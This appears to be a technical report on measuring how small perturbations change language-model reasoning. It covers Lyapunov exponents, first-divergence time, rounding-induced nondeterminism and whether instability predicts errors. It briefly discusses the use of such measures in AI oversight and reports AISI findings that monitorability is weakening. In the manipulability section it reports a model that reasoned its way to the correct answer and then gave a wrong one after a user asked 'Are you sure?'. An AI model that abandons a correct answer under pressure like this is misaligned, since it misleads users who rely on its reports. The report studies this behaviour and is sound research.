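# Measuring how sensitive a language model's reasoning is to small perturbations

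## What sensitivity means for a model that reasons in text

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from everything that comes before it. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, which considerably raises the share of hard problems they get right. The answer can still depend on details that shouldn't matter, such as how the user words the question or which other requests the server processes alongside it. Sensitivity is how much a small change at one point in the reasoning changes what follows. Physicists and mathematicians have long measured it in pendulums and weather models, as part of the study of dynamical systems, which are systems whose next state follows by a rule from the present one. Researchers have begun to apply the tools of that field to language models.

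### Generation as a feedback loop

Generation starts with the prompt. Software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model looks up a list of numbers for each token, its embedding. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, writes a layer as an addition:

x(ℓ+1) = x(ℓ) + f(x(ℓ))

Here x(ℓ) holds the lists for all tokens after ℓ layers, and f is the correction the next layer adds. The layer computes this correction partly by drawing on earlier tokens (attention) and partly by processing each token separately. Each layer's output lists are called hidden states, or activations. The model uses the newest token's last hidden state to compute a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary.

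A sampler picks each token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the token's score and T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens have scores of 2.0 and 1.6 and all others have negligible probability. The gap of 0.4 between them is the logit margin. The sampler picks the higher-scoring token 60% of the time at temperature 1, 69% at 0.5, and 98% at 0.1. Greedy decoding is the limit as T goes to zero, where the sampler always picks the higher-scoring token.

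The model then adds the chosen token to the end of the text and processes the longer text to produce the next token. If it wrote "6" where it might have written "4", every later token is based on text that contains the 6. This is why *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) treats decoding as a closed loop that may amplify small perturbations over time.

The loop contains two kinds of step that are easy to confuse. *Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) calls one token's path through the layers a vertical trajectory, and the path of the newest token's hidden state from one generated token to the next a horizontal trajectory. A vertical trajectory spans only 6 to about 100 layers by Farid's count, while a horizontal one continues for as long as the model generates tokens.

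### Where a perturbation can enter

A perturbation is a small change, deliberate or accidental, to the prompt, the numbers inside the network, or the sampling.

Changes to the prompt are the ones users make, but they have no natural size. Replacing "buys" with "purchases" and replacing "3" with "three" are both one-word edits, and it is hard to say which is smaller. Inside the network, the experimenter can set the size of a change exactly. For this reason, Jaca and colleagues add random numbers of a fixed total magnitude to the prompt's embeddings, then run the model deterministically. *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) similarly adds Gaussian noise to the input embeddings and measures at each step how far the noisy run has departed from the clean one. Computer hardware also introduces unintended changes of this kind whenever it rounds a sum differently. At the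 sampling stage, the experimenter can change the random seed, or force in the second most likely token at a chosen position and let the model continue.

Because text comes in whole tokens, a small perturbation can have no visible effect for a long time. Under greedy decoding, it changes the chosen token only if it changes which token scores highest. Two runs can therefore print identical text for hundreds of tokens while their hidden states differ slightly. When the top two scores are close enough, the perturbation can reverse their order, and the runs then choose different tokens. The number of tokens before that point is called the first-divergence time. After it, the runs are continuing different texts, and the difference between them is no longer small.

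Different wording need not lead to a different answer, though, so the important comparison is between outcomes. An outcome is the final answer with differences of wording removed, so "£8", "8 pounds" and "eight pounds" are the same outcome. The rule for removing these differences depends on the task. On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school mathematics problems, Chen and colleagues take the last number in the model's output. For short factual answers, *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats two answers as the same when each entails the other. Faults in the rule can distort the flip rate, which is the share of problems whose outcome changes under a perturbation. For example, if a model ends with "the answer is 8, which took 3 steps", a last-number rule records 3 instead of 8.

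### The Lyapunov exponent in two simple maps

The standard measure of sensitivity in dynamical systems is the Lyapunov exponent. The teaching site Complexity Explorer's *Lyapunov exponent* entry defines it as the rate at which two nearly identical trajectories separate over time. Two rules that act on a single number show how it works. The first doubles the number and keeps only the fractional part, so 0.6 becomes 1.2 and then 0.2. The second halves the number. We can run each rule from 0.200 and again from 0.201.

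| Step | Doubling, from 0.200 | Doubling, from 0.201 | Gap under doubling | Gap under halving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.008 | 0.000125 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 | 0.000016 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.512 | 0.000002 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.824 | 0.024 | 0.000001 |

Under doubling, the gap reaches 0.001 × 2⁹ = 0.512 in nine steps, about half of the whole range. To get the exponent λ, write the gap after n steps as the starting gap times exp(λn) and solve:

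λ = (1/n) × ln(gap after n steps / starting gap) = (1/9) × ln 512 = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The same calculation gives an exponent of −ln 2 when the separation halves at each step. A positive exponent means neighbouring trajectories move apart, and a negative one means they move closer together.

Exponential growth limits how far ahead we can predict. A gap of size δ that grows exponentially at rate λ takes about ln(1/δ)/λ steps to reach size 1. If the gap doubles at each step, a gap of a thousandth takes about ten steps and a gap of a millionth takes about twenty, so knowing the starting point a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about ten steps.

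The last row of the table is a warning to anyone who wants to estimate an exponent from data. The numbers cannot leave the range from 0 to 1, so the gap cannot keep growing, and at step ten it drops back to 0.024. Somebody who looked only at steps 0 and 10 would calculate an exponent of 0.32, less than half the true value. The measurement has to stop while the gap is still small, which gives a finite-time exponent, the same rate over a limited number of steps. (For text generation even the basic measurement is in dispute: Jaca and colleagues report sensitive dependence on initial conditions, while Farid lists the exponent of generation as not yet measured.)

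An exponent also doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. The halving rule has a negative exponent, but it takes every starting point towards 0, so it is always wrong if the right answer is 0.7.

### Irreproducible, wrong, manipulable

People who call a model's reasoning "unstable" may be referring to any of three separate properties. The model may give different answers when asked the same question twice, its answer may be wrong, or someone may be able to get it to change its answer.

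Irreproducibility is the most benign form of sensitivity. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test of one fixed prompt on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, under greedy decoding. The test varied only the batch, which is the group of requests that the hardware processes together. The prompt ran alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 identical requests, and among 128 mixed requests. In the batch of 8, the output diverged from the solo run at token 58, while the outputs in the other three batches matched the solo run. A test of one prompt shows that this can happen, but not how often. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports a broader comparison across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, in which accuracy under greedy decoding varied more for reasoning models than for others.

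Batching can unintentionally change the word at token 58, but this may not affect the final answer. If both runs still reach the correct answer of 8, the only problem is that the text is not reproducible. Irreproducible outcomes are more serious. When a question has one right answer and two runs give different answers, at least one run is wrong, even if the one the user sees is correct.

A model can repeat the same wrong answer when resampled. Tan and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and 15 more sampled at temperature 0.5, and counted an error as consistent if all sixteen answers were incorrect and meant the same thing. Errors that varied between samples were much rarer in larger models, while consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common.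 An answer is stable but wrong if it is incorrect and survives both perturbation and resampling. This experiment shows only that the consistent errors survive resampling.

Researchers found something similar when they gave language models a graduate economics exam with irrelevant passages, or red herrings, added to the questions. Anthropic's Sonnet 4 was the least affected, but only because its answers barely changed, whether or not they were correct. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) notes that this kind of robustness can mean "an unchanging mediocre answer as readily as a correct one". The exam study therefore scores correctness and consistency separately.

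An answer is manipulable if someone can alter it by deliberately choosing a change to the input, and a correct answer may be manipulable too. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, give an example from Qwen3-32B. The model correctly answered C to a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue is found. When the user replied "Are you sure?", the model worked through the options again in its chain of thought and concluded C, but then answered D. The user's challenge contained no new evidence, and nothing in the example suggests that the model would have answered incorrectly without it.

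Li and colleagues asked the model each question once, then challenged it eight times with expressions of doubt, appeals to experts or consensus, and suggested wrong answers. With reasoning mode on, Qwen3-32B had a flip rate of 12.0% on four-choice general-knowledge questions, 17.5% on MMLU-Pro (a harder set with up to ten choices) and 4.3% on GSM8K.

For geometrical reasons, a model's response to random noise is likely to be a poor guide to how easily it can be manipulated. A system has one exponent for each direction in its state space, and it may stretch perturbations strongly in a few directions while shrinking them in the rest. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, a random nudge typically puts only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction, whereas an attacker who finds the sensitive direction can put the whole nudge along it.

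### The claim under test

This report examines the claim that measured instability predicts which answers are wrong or which can be manipulated. Chen and colleagues test the first part by checking whether runs with stronger instability fail more often. The link is plausible because a model with a weak grasp of a problem will probably face more close calls between tokens, where small nudges take effect and mistakes also occur. But Tan and colleagues counted steady errors, which instability would not reveal. Chen and colleagues also found that a burst of instability early in a run can precede a recovery and a correct answer, whereas a late burst more often precedes a failure, so some instability may be part of correcting a mistake.

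Such a signal is most useful to people who oversee AI systems as they work. These overseers need to catch mistakes as well as unauthorised actions, as the *Technical primer* (2026) from AISI (the AI Security Institute, a British government research body) explains. Their existing methods are becoming less effective. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, from tests of models before release, that several of the properties that make systems monitorable are weakening.

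Most of this literature uses the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well a score predicts errors. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. For example, if two wrong answers have instability scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs to compare. The wrong answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three right ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and an AUROC below 0.5 means that right answers tend to get higher risk scores than wrong ones. Semantic entropy, which measures how widely repeated samples spread over different meanings, had an AUROC of 0.46 for Llama 3.1 8B on science questions when Tan and colleagues included only the steady kind of error.

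Chen and colleagues' instability score reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.74 on GSM8K, meaning that a random wrong run scored higher than a random right one between two thirds and three quarters of the time. That is clearly better than chance, but AUROC doesn't account for how rare errors are, which an overseer must consider. If 100 of 1,000 answers were wrong, a score in this range might flag 65 of the wrong answers and 270 of the right ones, so about four in five flags would be false alarms.

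## Estimating how fast two runs separate

In the doubling map, the state is a single number, and subtracting one run's state from the other's gives the gap between them. With a language model, the experimenter has to decide what counts as the state and how to measure distance, and the exponent depends on both decisions.

Jaca and colleagues compare several ways to represent a run's state. The simplest is the newest token's hidden state at the last layer. It is noisy because it mainly describes that one token, while the model's next step depends on the whole text. A sliding window over the last 16 hidden states gives a steadier signal, and windows of 8 or 32 give similar results. They also split the output into sentences and use a separate model to turn each one into a list of numbers, called a sentence embedding, which changes more smoothly because it covers many tokens. Comparing runs across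 layers gives a rate per layer, while comparing them across generated text gives a rate per token, so an exponent is hard to interpret without its unit.

To fit exponents, Jaca and colleagues use cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors (lists of numbers). This doubles the exponent they would get with ordinary (Euclidean) distance, because cosine distance is proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small. When the Euclidean distance between two vectors of equal magnitude grows tenfold, their cosine distance grows a hundredfold. The choice of distance can also change the shape of the curve. When they plot one pair of runs using four distances, two curves rise gradually and two jump.

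The experimenter runs the model deterministically from the original prompt and again from a slightly perturbed one, then records the logarithm of the distance between the two runs at every step. If the distance grows exponentially, its logarithm plotted against the step number forms a straight line, and the slope of that line is the finite-time exponent. The fit must use only the steps before the distance levels off. Because one pair of runs may be unusual, the experimenter should repeat the measurement with many perturbations and prompts.

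Physicists' standard method for avoiding the levelling off is to shrink the gap back to its original size after every step. They add up the logarithms of the growth factors and divide the total by the number of steps. *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (Jones, 2026) does this with a gap of one millionth, discarding the first 300 steps and measuring over the next 300. The method works there because the model feeds back a blend of possible tokens, which can change by any amount. In ordinary generation, once one run has written "6" and the other "4", the difference can't be shrunk to a millionth.

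### Stretching from layer to layer

Across layers, software can calculate the effect of an infinitesimal perturbation directly, without comparing two runs. The Jacobian of a layer is a matrix that gives the change in each output number for a tiny change in each input number. Multiplying the Jacobians of successive layers gives the Jacobian of the whole stack. The largest singular value of this matrix, also called its spectral norm, is the largest factor by which it stretches any perturbation. If this factor is 16 for a stack of 28 layers, the finite-time exponent is (1/28) × ln 16, or about 0.10 per layer. The textbook exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps, but a model has a finite number of layers, so Farid recommends finite-time versions across layers.

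The matrices are often too large to build. Attention links every token to the earlier ones, so its Jacobian covers all tokens at once. For 1,000 tokens with 1,536 numbers each, it has about 2.4 trillion entries and would fill nearly five terabytes at two bytes per entry. Power iteration finds the spectral norm without building the matrix. It starts with a random direction v, multiplies it by the Jacobian J, multiplies the result by the transpose of J, rescales the new vector to length 1 and repeats. Automatic differentiation, which also computes gradients in training, can do both multiplications.

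Suppose J stretches one direction threefold and leaves another unchanged, and v starts with equal parts of both. Each round multiplies the first part by nine and leaves the second unchanged. After two rounds the ratio is 81 to 1, so v points almost entirely along the stretched direction and the length of Jv is close to 3. Jaca and colleagues run 50 rounds. The method needs more rounds to pick out a direction when the two largest singular values are nearly equal.

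Perturbations can shrink over many steps even when the norm is large at every step. For example, a rule that turns the pair (a, b) into (4b, 0.1a) can stretch a perturbation fourfold, so its norm is 4 and the logarithm of the norm is 1.39. But the next step multiplies the stretched component by 0.1. Applying the rule twice therefore turns (a, b) into (0.4a, 0.4b), so every perturbation shrinks in the long run, with a logarithmic growth rate of −0.46 per step.

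Jones found this effect in a real model. In one scan of temperatures and other settings, the logarithm of the one-step norm had a median of 2.98 where the system was chaotic and 2.57 where it settled into a repeating cycle. The median exponent in the chaotic cases was only 0.30. In a sample of 24 settings, norms of blocks of up to four steps gave the correct sign of the exponent in only 13 cases, while norms of 16-step blocks gave it in 22. Farid found a similar pattern in Pythia, a family of small open models. Training makes each layer stretch perturbations more, but the stretched directions of consecutive layers become less aligned.

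*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computes full Jacobians of trained language models instead of a single norm. Jaca and colleagues summarise the paper as finding that early layers mostly rotate perturbations, while late layers have nearly symmetric Jacobians and compress perturbations into fewer and fewer directions. A symmetric matrix's norm equals its long-run growth factor, so one-layer norms should be less misleading in late layers than in early ones.

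### Exponents and errors in classifiers

The idea that exponents might reveal mistakes has a precedent in much simpler networks. Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, treated the layers of a classifier as time steps and calculated the largest exponent for each input. They first trained small networks to tell points inside a circle from points outside it. A map of the exponents over the plane showed ridges of high values along the boundary between the two classes. This makes sense because a tiny step across the boundary has to change the network's answer.

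They then trained a network with 16 hidden layers of 20 neurons to recognise handwritten digits, and it reached 98.88% accuracy. Images with larger exponents had a higher error rate and higher uncertainty, which they measured as the entropy of the averaged predictions of ten separately trained networks. When they gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent rose as the image approached the decision boundary and fell after the image crossed it.

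In this setting, a large exponent means that an input is close to a decision boundary. A digit that the network confidently misreads lies far from any boundary, so its exponent would be small. The ridges faded as Storm and colleagues made the layers wider, and language models have layers thousands of numbers wide. Their explanation for the fading relies on a mathematical limit of infinite width that trained language models don't necessarily approach, so it is unclear whether the ridges would appear in language models.

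Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, carried the approach over to a language model with 40 layers. Their quasi-Lyapunov exponent for a perturbation that enters at layer m is

λ = (1/(n − m)) × ln(size of the difference at layer n / size of the perturbation at layer m)

in the limit of a very small perturbation. They define a similar quantity over generated tokens. In the experiment they changed a single number in the hidden state at layer 10, 20, 30 or 39 and examined every number in the next layer's output. If a number changed by more than the original perturbation, they labelled that position divergent, and otherwise convergent. Shallow layers were mostly convergent and deep layers showed much more divergence.

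These labels are hard to interpret because a perturbation can grow while every position is labelled convergent. Each of the model's hidden states contains 5,120 numbers. If each number changes by 2% of the original perturbation, all of them are labelled convergent, but the total change is √5120 × 0.02, or 1.43 times the original. The hidden states also grow, by about 8% per layer from layer 10 onwards in measurements by Li, Leng and colleagues, so a perturbation that grows by 5% per layer shrinks as a fraction of the hidden state.

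Li, Leng and colleagues tested reasoning less directly. They set the 5% of activations closest to zero to exactly zero at each of the model's 40 layers, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They regard this as evidence of chaos, but changing activations at every layer is a much larger disturbance than a small change to the starting point, and a model could lose accuracy under it without being chaotic. The test also does not show that the questions the model gets wrong are those with larger exponents.

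### A hidden difference, then a jump

Jaca and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements of an ordinary reasoning model. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers and hidden states of 1,536 numbers, with greedy decoding. They added random perturbations, with a total size of about 0.00025 to 0.0005, to the prompt's embeddings. Rounding error would hide a much smaller perturbation, and a much larger one would change the first token.

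They first analyzed the parts of a single layer. The feed-forward block, which processes each token separately, has a spectral norm above 1 throughout the network. This guarantees only that the block stretches some direction, so they also averaged the squared stretch over all directions. That average exceeds 1 except in the first few layers. Attention has a norm above 1 at every layer, which grows roughly with the square root of the number of tokens.

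Normalization counteracts this. Before each block, it rescales the hidden state to a standard size. This removes the part of a perturbation that points along the hidden state and divides the rest by the state's size, so the perturbation shrinks more if an earlier block has enlarged the state. The addition in x + f(x) carries the original perturbation past the block unchanged. Together, these effects make a perturbation to one token grow over the first few layers, stay level through the middle of the network and shrink in the last layers. Jaca and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model, Phi-4-mini-instruct. Their results don't fit easily with the divergent deep layers that Li, Leng and colleagues report, although the two groups measured different things in different models.

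Across generated tokens, however, Jaca and colleagues found that both runs at first choose identical tokens in about 90% of pairs. During this stretch, the perturbation remains only in the hidden states, where the distance between the runs may even shrink, making the exponent negative. Then one run chooses a different token, and the distance jumps and soon levels off. An exponential curve fits such data poorly, so they also measured the first-divergence time.

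A further experiment, which limited attention to the most recent w tokens and varied w, suggests why the difference stays hidden for so long. With very small windows above one token, the runs separated almost at once. With intermediate windows they never separated, because the identical new tokens filled the window and pushed the perturbed prompt out of it. With large windows, which still included the prompt, the runs separated again, but after a delay. In the doubling map, each gap depends only on the previous gap. Here the model keeps attending to the perturbed prompt, which can disturb every new token again, so there is little reason to expect the gap to grow by a constant factor per token.

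Jaca and colleagues don't compare any of these measures with whether the answers are correct, so their results don't show whether runs that separate early are more often wrong. The two prompts they print are requests for a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel and an explanation of how childhood shapes personality, and neither request has a single right answer.

### What an exponent of 0.23 means

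Suppose the gap between two runs is 0.0001 at the start and 0.01 after 20 tokens. The exponent is (1/20) × ln(0.01/0.0001), or 0.23 per token. The calculation uses only the first and last gaps, so the result is the same however the gap changed in between.

| Token | Gap with smooth growth | Gap with a late jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |
| 19 | 0.0079 | 0.0001 |
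| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

If the gap grows smoothly, 0.23 is a property of the system, and measuring it over the first ten tokens is enough to predict the gap at token 20. If the gap jumps late, the exponent over the first 19 tokens is zero, and the jump cannot be predicted from those tokens. Fitting a straight line through all 21 points does distinguish the two cases. In the smooth case, the line has a slope of 0.23 and fits perfectly. In the jump case, it has a slope of 0.06 and explains only 14% of the variation. Anyone who reports an exponent for generated text should also report how well the line fits.

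When the gap between runs jumps from its starting size to its final size in one step, the exponent is the logarithm of a fixed ratio divided by the number of tokens before the jump, so it measures little more than the first-divergence time. It also depends on the size of the perturbation, which a true exponent does not. If the gap in the example had started at 0.000001 and jumped to 0.01 at the same token, the exponent would have been 0.46. Repeating the measurement with a smaller perturbation is therefore a good check, and Jones uses it to catch false exponents caused by rounding error.

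First-divergence time makes no assumption about the shape of the growth, but some pairs never diverge before the text ends. If 6 of 20 pairs are still identical after 1,000 tokens, averaging over only the other 14 makes the model look more sensitive than it is. The median over all 20 pairs avoids this, as does a curve showing the share of pairs still identical after each number of tokens.

A difference in hidden states is much more likely to change the text when the logit margin is small. Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, tested this on five copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that discuss a health-financing policy in a shared transcript. They picked tokens with small and large margins, pushed the hidden state once at a late layer, and checked whether the text changed within the next ten tokens. The text changed in 11.8% of 5,120 trials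 at small margins and in none of 2,560 trials at large ones. Some of the pushes were as large as the hidden state itself, but without the two largest sizes the text still changed in 3.7% of small-margin trials and in no large-margin trials. In a separate test, pushing the state in the direction that narrows the margin changed the text in 43% of trials, compared with 2.5% for pushes of the same size in the opposite direction.

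Suppose a hidden difference shifts the margin by 0.01 at each token, and one token in 500 has a margin small enough for that shift to change which token is chosen. The runs will then separate after about 500 tokens on average. If margins are spread evenly near zero, a perturbation ten times smaller will change the choice only about once in 5,000 tokens, so the runs will take ten times longer to separate. If the difference instead grew exponentially at 0.23 per token, the same reduction would delay separation by only ten tokens. An experiment can distinguish these two cases by varying the size of the perturbation.

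### A limit on the length of reasoning

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Limited Reasoning Space*, make the exponent do more work. They argue that small errors accumulate along a chain of thought until they overwhelm it, which would put a limit on how long a model can usefully reason. They take one reasoning step as the unit of time and write the error δ, the difference between the model's state and an ideal one, as

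δ(t+1) ≈ (I + J(t)) × δ(t) + ξ(t)

Here I is the identity matrix, J(t) is the Jacobian of the update at step t, and ξ(t) is fresh noise with variance σ². Each step multiplies the old error and adds a new one. If the error grows by a factor of ρ per step, the noise alone contributes σ² × (1 + ρ² + ρ⁴ + …) after N steps. Setting this sum equal to a tolerance Ψ, and writing λ for ln ρ, they get the maximum length:

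N* ≈ (1/(2λ)) × ln(1 + Ψ × (e^(2λ) − 1)/σ²)

The formula from Li, Wu and colleagues contradicts their conclusion that N* is inversely proportional to both the exponent and the noise. With a noise variance σ² of 0.01 and a tolerance Ψ of 1, an exponent of 0.1 gives 15.7 steps. Halving the exponent to 0.05 gives 24.4 steps, whereas inverse proportion would give 31.4. Halving the noise variance while keeping the exponent at 0.1 gives only 19.1. As the exponent approaches zero, N* approaches Ψ/σ², or 100 steps, because noise adds up even when nothing amplifies it. If the formula is right, making a model more stable extends its reasoning by less than the paper claims.

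A deeper problem is that the derivation takes the growth rate from the spectral radius of each step's matrix. The spectral radius is the long-run growth factor when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. It is 0.63 both for the rule that turns (a, b) into (4b, 0.1a) and for the rule that turns (a, b) into (0.1b, 4a), yet applying the first and then the second multiplies b by 16. When the matrix changes from step to step, as it does here, the spectral radii don't determine whether errors grow. Li, Wu and colleagues also assume that a slightly different state always leads to a slightly different next step, which is hard to reconcile with the jumps that Jaca and colleagues observed.

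Calculating Jacobians during generation would be too slow, so Li, Wu and colleagues use attention entropy instead, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its attention over earlier tokens. They set the estimated growth rate to β + α × (mean attention entropy), where α and β are calibrated constants. The linear relation is an assumption, and one reason to doubt it is that the maximum possible entropy rises with the length of the text, from 4.6 for 100 tokens to 6.9 for 1,000, so the estimate can increase simply because the model has written more.

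Halo, the paper's system, adds up these estimates as the model reasons. When the total reaches a threshold, the model summarises its work, discards the rest and continues from the original question and the summary. With a Llama 3 model of 70 billion parameters, Halo scored 76.4% on RULER, a set of long-context tasks. The paper highlights a threefold improvement over another method, AdaCoT, which scored 25.1%. The closest competitor, CoT-Valve, scored 65.8% and used fewer tokens than Halo. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, Halo scored 42.7% and CoT-Valve 40.2%.

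The Omni-MATH figures are also inconsistent. In the main comparison, ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning scores 12.5% with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. In a second comparison on the same benchmark, it scores 76.8% with Llama 3.1 at the same size and 42.5% with a version about a ninth as large. The change of model version is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Halo's gains, even if they are real, are weak evidence about exponents. A running total of positive numbers always reaches the threshold eventually, so Halo may work just because it makes the model summarise every so often. Comparing it with a method that summarises on a fixed schedule would settle this, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Li, Wu and colleagues also report that accuracy collapses on chains longer than about 20 steps, but harder problems need longer chains, and a model would do worse on those problems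 even if errors didn't accumulate.

### Systems that repeat the same step

A more basic objection to using Lyapunov exponents on language models is that they might reveal very little about how a model thinks. In physics, the rule that takes a system from one state to the next is often simple, and the interesting behaviour comes from applying it many times. A language model's rule is very complicated, and most of the cognitive work may happen within a single pass through the layers. Measuring how fast the outputs drift apart treats that pass as a black box. The objection is strong against broad claims about chaos and reasoning, though it weakens as models do more of their work in long chains of thought or in conversation with each other. It is also weaker against the narrower claim that instability predicts errors, since a measure can predict errors without explaining how the model thinks.

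The exponent is better justified when the same step repeats. Looped transformers pass the hidden state through one block of layers repeatedly before producing a token, so the rule stays fixed and no token choice interrupts it. *Lyapunov Spectral Analysis of Loop Transformer Dynamics* compares two of these models by estimating a separate exponent for each direction. Ouro-1.4B is mildly chaotic, while Huginn-0125 converges in all directions. In both, large expansions and contractions nearly cancel. Ouro spreads them over 25 sub-layers, whereas in Huginn they cancel between the first block and the component that feeds the input back in. Measurements at eight points during Huginn's training show that it became convergent early and stayed that way.

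One-step norms can be misleading here too. Buehlmaier (2026), in *LayerNorm as Implicit Gain Control in Looped Transformers*, found that a looped block contracted in the long run at every fixed point he verified, even where its norm was above 1. *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* reports that successful models had a largest exponent of about 0.1, slightly on the chaotic side of zero, and that normalization moved exponents towards zero and raised accuracy. These results compare whole models, but an overseer needs to know which of a single model's answers to distrust.

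In a group of models, each round of discussion can serve as the repeated step. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, had committees of five models debate policy questions for 20 rounds. After each round, every member gave numerical preferences over three options. They averaged these preferences within each committee, calculated the mean distance between repeated runs, and fitted a line to the logarithm of that distance from round 3 to round 20.

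Five-member committees ran on commercial services at temperature 0 with identical prompts. On one health-policy question, the exponent was 0.022 per round when all members used the same model and had no assigned roles. It was 0.054 with roles added and 0.095 with different models but no roles. Combining roles with different models gave 0.052, so more diversity didn't always mean more divergence. Over the 17 rounds of the fit, the distance between runs grows by a factor of 1.5 at the lowest rate and 5 at the highest. Showing members 3 earlier arguments instead of 15 lowered the exponent in all four scenarios tested.

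These runs started from the same prompt, so their separation reflects uncontrolled variation in the services as well as amplification. To isolate amplification, Shimao and colleagues also ran committees of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in a fully deterministic setup where exact repeats were identical. They gave the committees each scenario in its original wording and in 19 versions that were reworded or reformatted without changing the meaning. The committees still drifted apart and often reached different decisions. The decisions often varied less when the members judged independently instead of debating.

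The mean distance between paired committees can rise smoothly even if each pair separates suddenly, because different pairs may separate in different rounds. The follow-up by Shimao and Khern-am-nuai suggests that something like this happens. They continued 15 discussions in which perturbing a hidden state had already changed a token. The text stayed different in all 15, but preferences or decisions changed in only four, and three ended with a different final decision. Shimao and colleagues describe their exponent as an operational index and don't claim to have proved chaos. Their policy questions have no correct answers, so the exponents can't be checked against accuracy.

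Jones does make that check, using the system that feeds back a blend of tokens. Its next input is the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their probabilities, instead of a single chosen token. With the prompt fixed and only the latest blend fed back, the system is a smooth map that repeats exactly, and its exponent is well defined. Its Jacobian is the product of the network's Jacobian and the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's predicted probabilities, divided by the temperature T. The covariance is large when several quite different tokens compete and close to zero when one token dominates, so near-ties between tokens directly affect the exponent.

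Jones then asked whether chaos in this loop predicts mistakes in ordinary sampled answers. On 4,000 multiplications of two-digit numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts that made the loop chaotic. When Jones adjusted for each problem's difficulty, the model was 0.15 points more accurate on those prompts, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to 1.7. The entropy of the model's first-token probabilities, which takes a single forward pass to compute, accounted for nearly all of the original gap.

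## Setting the size of the perturbation above rounding error

A perturbation should be small, because an exponent or a Jacobian describes the effect of an infinitesimal one, but it must also be large enough to exceed rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round the result of nearly every operation. If a perturbation is too small, rounding erases it or swamps its effect, and the experimenter measures rounding error instead of the model's sensitivity. Rounding can also change a model's text without any perturbation, so anyone studying sensitivity needs to know how often that happens.

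### Why identical prompts can give different text

Language models commonly run in BF16 or FP16, 16-bit formats that take half as much memory as the 32-bit format FP32. Each format can represent only certain numbers, and the gaps between them widen as the numbers get larger.

| Format | Gap just above 1 | Gap between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 0.0078 | 0.125 |
| FP16 | 0.00098 | 0.0156 |
| FP32 | 0.00000012 | 0.0000019 |

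Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of the additions. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next BF16 number, 1.0078, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. Adding them to 1 one at a time gives 1, because each is less than half the gap. In FP32, both orders give the same result. The paper also appeared as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

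Each number in a hidden state depends on sums of thousands of products, which the processor splits into parts and works on in parallel. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical post from an AI company, attributes varying output to changes in batch size, which depends on how busy the server is. When the batch size changes, the software may split the sums differently. The post rejects the common explanation that the parts finish in an unpredictable order, because a typical pass through a model adds its numbers in a fixed order, and repeating one matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results every time. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), a post about the serving software SGLang, also attributes the variation to batch size. Changing the type or number of processors can change the order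 of addition too.

Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, examined the processor's instructions and found that "16-bit" models do most of their internal arithmetic in FP32. These models lose precision mainly when they store each operation's result in 16 bits. A tiny difference between two FP32 sums usually disappears when the results are stored, but if the sums lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, the difference grows to a whole 16-bit step.

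### When a rounding error changes a token

Under greedy decoding, the chosen token cannot change if every score moves by less than half the margin between the top two scores. For example, if the top token has a score of 5.00 and the runner-up 4.98, the margin is 0.02. If every score then moves by less than 0.01, the top token stays above 4.99 and all the others stay below it.

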